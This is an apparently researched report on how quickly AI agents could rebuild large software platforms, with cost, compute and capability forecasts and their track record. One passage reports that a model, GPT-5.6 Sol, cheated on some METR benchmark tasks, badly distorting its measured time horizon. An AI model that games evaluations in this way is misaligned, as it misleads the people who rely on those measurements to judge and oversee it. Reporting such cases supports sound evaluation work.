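Element Logic, a warehouse automation company, came much closer to rebuilding a platform in days. In June 2026 six of its engineers used agents to rebuild the core of its warehouse platform in four days, according to the Software Architecture Gathering (2026) conference programme. By the end, the system ran from start to finish against a simulator of AutoStore, a robotic storage system. A test environment installed the latest version every 15 minutes.

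The engineers kept all the code in one place and ran many agent sessions in parallel. Automatic AI checks replaced most human review. The architect who describes the project had cared about clean code for almost two decades and had not believed this was possible until it happened. Six people worked for four days, a total of 24 working days, which is very little for the core of a commercial platform, though the engineers already knew what the software had to do.

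The architect's open questions are mostly about the work that remains after the code is written. The system was not ready for production, and the team had taken design shortcuts that it would have to fix later. The team also had to settle how to govern the data, what the approach would cost, and whether people could keep working this way beyond one intense week.

The simulator probably explains part of the difference between four days for Element Logic and five months for Scion. A simulated warehouse can show that the software sends a robot to the right place, but a real one also has damaged boxes, staff who put goods on the wrong shelf and customers' computer systems that may each send orders in a slightly different form. Engineers can restart a simulator after a failed test, whereas a fault in a working warehouse can stop deliveries. We can't tell from this account how much of the platform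 the engineers rebuilt, so the two projects don't give a reliable ratio between writing the code and everything else. But they are consistent with a first working version taking days and a dependable service taking months.

### A social network's code on the third day

If a new company's agents finished a perfect copy of a large social network's code on the third day, and the company rented enough machines to run it, the first person to sign up would still see an empty page, because nobody else would have posted anything.

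The original network's value comes largely from people and records that aren't in its code. The copy has no posts, photographs or lists of friends. It includes the software that chooses what to show each person, but that software learns from a history of what people have read and clicked on, which the copy doesn't have yet. The company could show everyone the same popular posts at first, but only after people had posted some.

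Attracting a few users would not help a copied social network much, because most of their friends would still be on the original. If 1% of the original's users joined the copy at random, someone with 200 friends on the original would find about two of them there. Friends tend to move together, so a new network could do better by starting with one school or town, but that strategy gives up most of the benefit of software built for hundreds of millions of people. Agents could write advertisements and answer new members' questions, but they couldn't make anyone's friends join.

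The company would also need permission from others. A literal copy of the code would probably infringe the original owner's copyright. If agents had instead written the code by studying how the network behaves, the legal position would be less clear, and the company might still be sued. The company would also need music licences for its videos and approval from the companies that run the app stores. Before spending much, advertisers would want evidence that people were using the service. Agents can draft a contract in minutes, but they can't control how long the other side takes to sign it.

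From its first day with real users, a platform needs somebody to deal with threats, stolen accounts and court orders. Agents could handle most routine cases. Regulators and courts would still expect a person or company to answer for the decisions, and staff would need procedures for cases the software handles badly. The original platform's staff have had years to learn which cases those are.

The same copy would be worth far more to the original network's owner, for example as a translation into a faster programming language, because the owner already has the users, records, contracts and staff. It would still have to test the new code and switch to it without interruption, as Anthropic did with Scion. The copy's value to a company with hundreds of millions of users on another product would be somewhere in between, because the company could invite them to join but would still have to persuade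 them to stay.

### Systems that need not match the original

Newman's essay suggests a way around part of this problem. Git is the product of 20 years of engineering, but Anthropic didn't have to reproduce it. Git has to serve strangers who may exchange code only once every few years, while everyone who uses Scion works in one company with a permanent connection. Scion's engineers could drop whatever their colleagues didn't need, and Scion fetches code about a hundred times as fast as Git for Anthropic's purposes.

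If agents make custom software cheap enough, many companies may prefer something smaller than the platform they now use. A taxi firm in one city needs to match riders with drivers and take payments, but it doesn't need to handle the rules and currencies of 10,000 cities. An association with 50,000 members could build a private social network for them without having to win users from other networks, and their posts might fit on a few machines. Building systems like these would take far less work than copying the whole platform.

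However, a custom system takes more of the work that agents shorten least, because someone has to decide which features to leave out. Examining the old system reveals what it does, but not which features people would miss. The company also has to maintain the new system alone, while users of a shared product split the cost of upkeep. Anthropic doesn't recommend Scion as a general replacement for Git. It expects other companies to run into similar limits within 6 to 12 months and thinks it would be inefficient for each to solve the problem separately, so it is sharing its design ideas with GitHub, GitLab and the open-source community.

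GitLab is building a faster system that keeps Git's way of working. In its early internal tests, some jobs ran up to 50 times as fast, although these were the best results under particular conditions. If shared products improve this quickly, fewer companies will have a reason to build their own.

Custom systems are most useful to organisations that want a platform's functions for their own use. They help much less with taking the platform's customers, who may depend on features that a smaller version leaves out. A local taxi app could work well for someone's daily commute, but they would still need Uber when they travelled.

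## What a platform would cost in tokens, money and computing capacity

Carlini reports that agents built a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million. Each line therefore cost about 20 cents and took 21,400 tokens, of which the agents wrote 1,400. If a line of code is ten tokens long, the agents wrote about 140 tokens for each token that ended up in the program.

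### Ten million lines in three days

At the same cost per line, a platform of 10 million lines would cost $2 million and take 14 billion written tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pausing produces about 13 million in three days, so roughly 1,100 agents could write all 14 billion in that time. That speed is realistic, since spot checks in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

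Real agents write far more slowly on average, because they also read files and wait for the program to compile and the tests to finish. Over the two weeks, each of Carlini's 16 agents averaged about 7 tokens a second. The agents that translated Bun averaged about 11, if all 64 ran the whole time. At the pace of Carlini's agents, writing 10 million lines in three days would take about 7,500 agents.

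### Whether larger programs cost more per line

The $2 million figure assumes that a line of code costs the same in a large program as in a small one. The projects described earlier are only a rough test of this assumption, because they differ in much more than size.

| Project | Lines | Cost at list prices | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | Just under $20,000 | 20 cents |
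| Bun in Rust | About 1 million | $165,000 | 16 cents |
| Call of Duty | Not reported | $200,000 to $250,000 | Unknown |
| FastRender | Over 1 million | Not reported | Perhaps 50 cents or more |

Token counts are a poor way to compare these projects. The Call of Duty agents used 500 to 700 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as the compiler agents, but cost only 10 to 13 times as much. Part of the reason is that a model has to process the whole conversation again at every step. Providers store, or *cache*, the text it has already processed and charge much less for using it again. Willison (2026) quotes the full count for Bun, which includes 72 billion cached tokens and 5.9 billion fresh ones. Bun's agents reread about 100 tokens for each one they wrote. The game cost 30 to 50 cents per million tokens and the compiler more than $9, so Carlini's token count for the compiler probably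 leaves out most of the rereading. Heumann also used cheaper models for the game.

The browser's cost is even less certain. Lin reports that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens, but some of those may have gone into the company's other experiments. At 50 cents per million tokens, each trillion tokens would add about 50 cents per line to the cost of the million-line browser.

These figures don't rise steadily with program size. Bun is ten times as large as the compiler and cost slightly less per line, though its agents were translating a finished design and used a newer model. The Resident Evil 4 agents used about 38,000 tokens per line, but less than 4% as many tokens in total as the Call of Duty agents. Model and method evidently matter at least as much as size. There are still reasons to expect a larger program to cost more per line.

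One reason is that the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose each step adds 600 tokens. After 200 steps the conversation is 120,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 12 million. In a larger program, an agent has to read more before it can make a change, and the model processes that extra text again at every later step. Carlini found that new agents spent significant time finding their way around, especially in large projects. A platform made of separate services would reduce this problem, because most agents would need to read only one service.

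Another is the work of joining the parts. We can guess at the size of this effect from Boehm's formulas, in which 10 million lines take 126 to 251 times as much effort as 100,000 lines, depending on the kind of project, though there are only 100 times as many lines. If agents' costs grew in the same way, 10 million lines would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. The formulas describe human teams, and agents could do better or worse.

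Larger programs also need more repeated testing. A program ten times as large needs roughly ten times as many changes and ten times as many tests, so running every test after every change would take about a hundred times as much testing. Companies avoid most of this, but not all, by running only the tests relevant to each change.

Bun's log of changes shows how much work can remain after the code is first written. On the first day of the translation, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines in 48 commits (saved sets of changes). Over the full 11 days they made 6,502 commits, and most of the later ones fixed errors and failing tests. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the $165,000 doesn't seem to include the machines that ran Bun's tests, which appeared to have been busy ever since. Lockwood also found that the number of unmerged changes from Bun's automated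 account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. Not all of those changes would have concerned the translation, but the cost of a rewrite clearly continues after the tests first pass.

For a rough estimate, 20 cents to $1 a line seems reasonable, which puts 10 million lines at $2 million to $10 million.

### What people and agents would charge for the same platform

The earlier estimate for creating a platform of 30 million lines was 3,000 to 10,000 engineer-years. Converting that to money requires an hourly cost, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The same article estimates that using GPT-5 for a task that takes the engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10, because the task needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million.

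| Way of producing 30 million lines | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | $50 to $100 an hour | $300 million to $2 billion |
| Agents, from scratch, by line | 20 cents to $1 a line | $6 million to $30 million |
| Agents, from scratch, by task | $1 to $10 for each hour an engineer would need | $6 million to $200 million |
| People, translating existing code | Anthropic's and Sumner's estimates | $17 million to $120 million |
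| Agents, translating existing code | 56 times the cost of Bun | $9 million |

The gotree rebuild falls in the lower part of the range by task. It cost $251, or about 40 cents to $3 for each hour that Epoch AI estimates a person would have needed.

Estimates of what it would cost human engineers to translate a large codebase vary widely. Anthropic says that migrating a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years. But Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years for Bun comes to $300,000 to $600,000 at Epoch AI's hourly rates. By that estimate, the agents cut Anthropic's cost by about half to three-quarters, and the larger benefit was finishing in 11 days.

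The comparison understates what agents cost relative to people when they build from scratch. The human figure covers a tested product that customers use, while 20 cents a line bought a compiler that its maker doesn't consider a replacement for a real one. The agents' figures also leave out the cost of the people who direct them, the test machines and most failed attempts. A company that ran the whole job three times, as Krieger did with his port, might pay nearly three times as much. Even then, only the highest estimate for agents would exceed the lowest estimate for people.

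Some users pay far less than these prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Heumann put the cost of the Call of Duty project at about €1,200 with flat-rate subscriptions, less than a hundredth of its cost at list prices. Companies that sell coding agents subsidise subscriptions to attract users, but a $200 monthly plan from OpenAI covers only $5,000 to $6,000 of use. A company shouldn't expect to build a whole platform on these subscriptions.

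### How many agents one company could run

The cost in money depends on the total work, but the computing capacity needed depends on how many agents must run at once. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million human workers on tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI was using about 44% of its computing power to run models for users, and Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day.

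Converting tokens into workers is the hard part. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. Based on the tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks, it would equal that of only 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and gave a range of 400,000 to 300 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world. One of its methods divides AI companies' revenue by the cost of keeping an AI worker busy, so the result depends more on what customers buy than on what the chips could do.

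Both estimates are too general for coding agents, whose long conversations use a lot of a chip's memory. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system, running the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, served 57.5 agents per GPU, or 61,400 per megawatt, at 30 or more tokens a second each. The older H200 served 1.4 agents per GPU.

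NVIDIA tuned its own entry, which works out to about 1,700 tokens a second per GPU, but a separate estimate is similar. Epoch AI's calculation for a similar open model, Kimi K2.6, implies about 1,800 for conversations of 25,000 tokens and about a twelfth as many for conversations of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6 and guesses that half of the GPT-5.5 price is profit, so the larger model probably takes about four times as much computing per token.

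The 7,500 agents needed to write 10 million lines in three days would therefore take about 130 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs in the best case. With very long conversations and a model that needs as much computing power as GPT-5.5, they would take about 6,000.

The largest AI companies have far more than that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably had about 1.4. Some outside forecasts put each at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A company can't give all of this to one project, because it also has to train models, run experiments and serve customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million very fast AI researchers by the end of 2027.

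If a company with 5 gigawatts of power used 6% of it to run agents, and half of that share reached the AI chips, it could run about 9 million agents under NVIDIA's test conditions. With very long conversations and a larger model, it could run about 200,000. Older chips would lower the number further, but chips and software are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

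These figures count running agents, whether or not they produce anything useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Which limit comes first

Money is the smallest obstacle to a leading AI company building a platform in days. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day, so even the $200 million estimate for a platform of 30 million lines is less than two days of that spending. A lack of chips is also unlikely to prevent it. In the earlier example of a platform needing 10,000 engineer-years, 100,000 agents finished in ten days if there was little serial work. Even under the cautious assumptions, the company could run that many agents on about 3% of its computing power.

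An ordinary company has to rent agents from providers that may be short of capacity. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Writing 10 million lines of code at Bun's rate would take about 800 billion tokens, including cached ones. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion in one month, but a smaller firm that suddenly asked for thousands of agents for three days might have to wait for them.

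Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, ran about 100 agents on the open-source project OpenClaw for 30 days. The bill was $1.3 million, but would have been about $300,000 without the more expensive "fast mode". The lower figure works out to about $100 per agent per day. At that rate, renting 7,500 agents for three days would cost about $2.3 million, close to the per-line estimate.

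If money and agents were available, the first limit would be work that has to be done in sequence. A hundred teams like Carlini's could produce 10 million lines, but they would still take two weeks. To finish in three days, each team would need about 75 agents, each working at the same pace as before, although even 16 interfered with one another's work on the Linux kernel.

The Bun translation hit the same limit during the ten days of repairs after the code was written. Under Anthropic's migration guide, only one process rebuilds the program, because a rebuild takes too many computing resources for every agent to run its own. Agents submit their fixes in batches and wait for the result, so adding agents would lengthen the queue.

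A company could pay to shorten some of this by using a fast mode only for the agents whose work holds up the others. Fast mode multiplied Steinberger's bill by more than four, but if a tenth of the tokens needed it, the total cost would rise by about a third. Faster agents would not speed up the tests or people's decisions.

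## Forecasts of agent ability and how they have fared

Money and chips are of little use without capable agents, so how soon a company could rebuild a platform in days depends on how fast agents improve. Most forecasts of that improvement rely on METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays people to do its tasks. They are software, machine learning and security professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they get the same instructions as the agents. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. We can write the curve as

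*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*H*/*t*)^β

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, because when *t* equals *H* both sides are 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, at about 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. These figures imply a β of about 1. If the curve kept that shape at higher success rates, the model would succeed 95% of the time on 50-minute tasks and 99% of the time on 10-minute tasks. This is only an illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would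 take many more very short tasks to measure.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. According to figures Cotra collects in Planned Obsolescence, the horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and 2025, every 118 days from 2024, and about every three and a half months in 2025 alone. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and at the fastest by a factor of almost 11.

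The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change too.

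Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be an equal step in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so trends that include those years may exaggerate the underlying progress.

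### Why horizons became hard to measure in 2026

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and by February 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as "nearly saturated", though METR had enlarged it only weeks before. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six tries. METR had estimated, rather than measured, how long a person would need for 14 of the 19. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had first published a horizon of 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its calculation.

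Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

METR updated its plot in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. In the announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are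 improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 about 43, and the trend within 2025 about 54. Cotra had relied mostly on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and later thought the latest year's trend would have been a better guide.

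Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours weeks after the forecast. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though METR might be unable to measure horizons that long.

Cotra's original forecast may turn out to be closer than the revision. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours in late 2026. This is probably for a 50% success rate, since Naam's figures for an 80% rate work out to about 6 to 9 hours. The estimate is also indirect, because Todd converted scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability into task lengths. Still, it falls between Cotra's original median and 80th percentile, and well below 100 hours.

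Forecasters were generally too cautious. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
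| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He says his own errors came partly from being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often assumed something halfway between it and the slower, earlier trend.

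Forecasts were furthest off on benchmarks whose answers a computer can check. Forecasts about the wider economy were closer, and Todd says he and most others were right not to expect large effects on output or employment by now. METR found a similar split between coding and judgement. This split matters for a platform because a computer can check only part of the work on it.

### The superhuman coder

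*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. It depends on when a company first develops a *superhuman coder*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can do the coding involved in AI research, in any researcher's speciality, on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must be able to run 30 of these agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget. The agents would not have to choose which experiments to run.

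For a company with 1,000 research engineers, this means 30,000 agents. Working day and night, they would do 21.6 million hours of engineering a day, or about 10,800 engineer-years. That matches the top estimate of the work needed to create a 30-million-line platform, before any losses to coordination. Under the formula for calendar time, the agents' speed would also cut two years of one engineer's serial work to less than six days, not counting fixed-length tests and decisions that people have to make.

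Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about six weeks of human work would be enough, while Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The second started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each ability the benchmark leaves out. After allowing for other influences, Lifland's median date was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters' was 2033. In May 2025, in response to criticism, Lifland moved the horizon model's median from 2027 to 2029 and the benchmark model's from 2028 to 2030.

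Progress has since been faster than they assumed. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. By Naam's figure, the horizon was 4 hours by April 2026, or four doublings in 13 months. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after its publication would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up as AI systems improve their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, notes that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

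Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of this at around 6%. Redwood expected that by early 2027 AI would make research engineers at leading companies perhaps twice as productive, and would succeed more often than not on tasks that would take a skilled engineer, new to the problem, a full working day.

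Some of the forecasts behind that caution have proved too low. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to predict that models would complete 16-hour tasks at 50% success and 3-hour tasks at 80% by the end of 2026, and models reached both by about May. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the gain to AI. Neither miss settles whether AI will do all of Anthropic's research by early 2027, which is a much stronger claim.

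### From 12 hours to an engineer-year

Lifland and Jurkovic count a work-year as 2,000 hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4, doublings. The table counts from early February 2026, when Anthropic released the model, and includes both ends of the model's confidence interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 212 days |
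|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | August 2028 | January 2031 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | March 2028 | May 2030 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | July 2027 | December 2028 |

Starting from the 12-hour estimate, the two doubling times give dates more than two years apart, and uncertainty in the starting point widens the range further. Starting from 35 hours in November 2026, the middle of Todd's range, would give August 2028 and April 2030. Going from 12 hours to 35 in about nine months would mean a doubling every six months, closer to the slow rate than the fast one. That comparison mixes METR's measurement with an estimate from a different index, so it is weak evidence that the trend has slowed.

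### Why this does not date a rebuilt platform

An agent with a 50% horizon of one engineer-year would still fail half of the tasks of that length. The 80% horizon, the task length at which agents fail about one in five tasks, is 4 hours for Mythos Preview. It would reach 2,000 hours in November 2028 at the fast rate and June 2031 at the slow one. Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success gives little information about reliability, and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

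METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, agents never have to work with other agents, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. Building a platform involves all the difficulties that these tasks mostly leave out.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark results and real work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, roughly 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would imply. Redwood had allowed for only a factor of two. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. A company's own expert may finish in minutes a job that takes a newcomer hours, and METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's. According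 to Naam, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the fast doubling time may not apply to this kind of work.

For the best-specified work, estimates of agent ability are instead too low. Cotra thinks agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on jobs such as writing a C compiler when their measured horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours. An owner translating its own code might therefore be able to rely on agents years before an outsider could.

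The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent takes to finish it. On the 19-day MirrorCode run, the agent was perhaps 5 to 10 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a task that takes an engineer a year would take an agent 5 to 10 weeks. If a platform contains one indivisible task of that length, agents with a one-year horizon could not rebuild it in days. But if it consists of tasks that take an engineer a few weeks each, as Cotra suspects of most large projects, agents would not need a one-year horizon to build it.

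### Forecasts about whole programs

A few forecasts concern whole programs. In January 2026 Willison predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI, because browsers come with public test suites that agents can check their work against. Cursor announced its browser within weeks, and he wrote that he might have been off by three years. The browser was about the quality he had had in mind, although he did not expect it to compete with Chrome soon.

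Redwood described a harder test. It reasoned that if Anthropic's prediction were on track, agents should usually be able to rewrite the Rust compiler from scratch in C by about October or November 2026. The new compiler would have to compile programs about as quickly as the original, and those programs would have to run about as fast. Carlini's C compiler from early 2026 fell well short of that standard because the programs it produced were slow, though newer models could no doubt do better.

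Lifland and Jurkovic came closest to forecasting work on the scale of a platform. One of their milestones is an agent that can reliably do month-long projects of up to 10,000 changed lines, with clear instructions and tests. They then estimated how much longer agents would need to do the same in codebases of over 500,000 lines, then without tests and from a vague description, and then across several codebases that work together. The medians for these three steps add up to about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for the professional forecasters, at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

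MirrorCode suggests that agents were near the month-long milestone by mid-2026, at least when they had a program to copy. Starting from there, at the 2024 pace of AI progress, agents would complete the three steps between early 2027 and early 2029, or sooner if progress has sped up. The forecasters expected removing the tests to take longest, which fits with agents doing much worse on ProgramBench than on MirrorCode. They allowed only one or two months for projects that span several codebases, because they thought the earlier steps would cover most of the difficulty. That looks optimistic, because agents on Lolbench often missed places that needed changing even within a single codebase.

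## How faster engineering would affect AI progress

How much an AI company's models improve from faster engineering depends on how much of its research is engineering and what else slows the research.

### How software work turns into better models

Some of the gain comes from faster training code, which gets more training out of the same GPUs. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speed-ups, since they depend on how slow the starting code is.

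Researchers also need code for every experiment. To test a new way of selecting training data, for example, someone has to write the selection program, start the training runs and measure the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, though its computing capacity had grown too. Agents at OpenAI have also become good at repairing the internal software that experiments run on. Several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with these repairs, but attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them.

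Faster engineering could also improve the material that models learn from. Much recent training uses *environments*, which are tasks that a model attempts and a program scores. An environment for booking flights needs an imitation booking site and a check on whether the model chose the right flight. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) suggest that cheap coding agents could build richer and harder environments, which would improve models even without a scientific discovery. Copies of platforms might be useful for this. For example, an imitation of Slack could be a good place for agents to practise office work even if no business would rely on it.

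This route may be important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress in AI software. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

### Choosing experiments and running them

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into *experiment implementation*, the engineering work of writing, running and monitoring experiments, and *experiment selection*, which is having ideas, deciding which to test and working out what the results mean. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because it is easier to tell whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

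Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work more finely, listing over sixty tasks in six categories and rating how far AI can automate each. OpenAI used the same categories to sort the output of its coding agents. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, including clearly more technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

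Research also needs computing capacity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides into three uses: running experiments, running AI agents that do research, and training the finished models. A shortage of compute for any of these could hold back progress. The uses also compete, since a GPU running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time.

### Amdahl's law for research

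Amdahl's law gave the limit on how far extra agents could shorten a software project. It also gives a first estimate of what faster engineering does for research:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of research time that goes on engineering, and *s* is how many times faster the engineering becomes.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four spent on engineering and six on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results, so *f* is 0.4. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, it takes 0.4 weeks and the project takes 6.4, a speed-up of about 1.6. If engineering took no time, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7, so making engineering ten times as fast gives almost all the possible benefit.

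The 0.4 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Even if agents worked infinitely fast, the overall speed-up would be 5 times if they could do 80% of the work and 20 times if they could do 95%. A company whose agents already do 40% of the work ten times as fast would gain more by giving them more of the work than by making them faster. Making them 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up from 1.56 to 1.66, while raising their share of the work to 60% at the old tenfold speed raises it to 2.2.

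Anthropic has already run into this limit, and not only in code review. Its staff came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

### Using cheap engineering in place of compute

The calculation treats the other six weeks as fixed. But researchers who can have any program written in minutes would probably work differently, and some of the changes would save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate how much compute. They assumed that AI made coding about 100 times as fast while people still chose the experiments, then guessed the effect of each change.

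| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating GPUs on the most valuable project, whose next experiment is always ready | 1.5 to 3 times |
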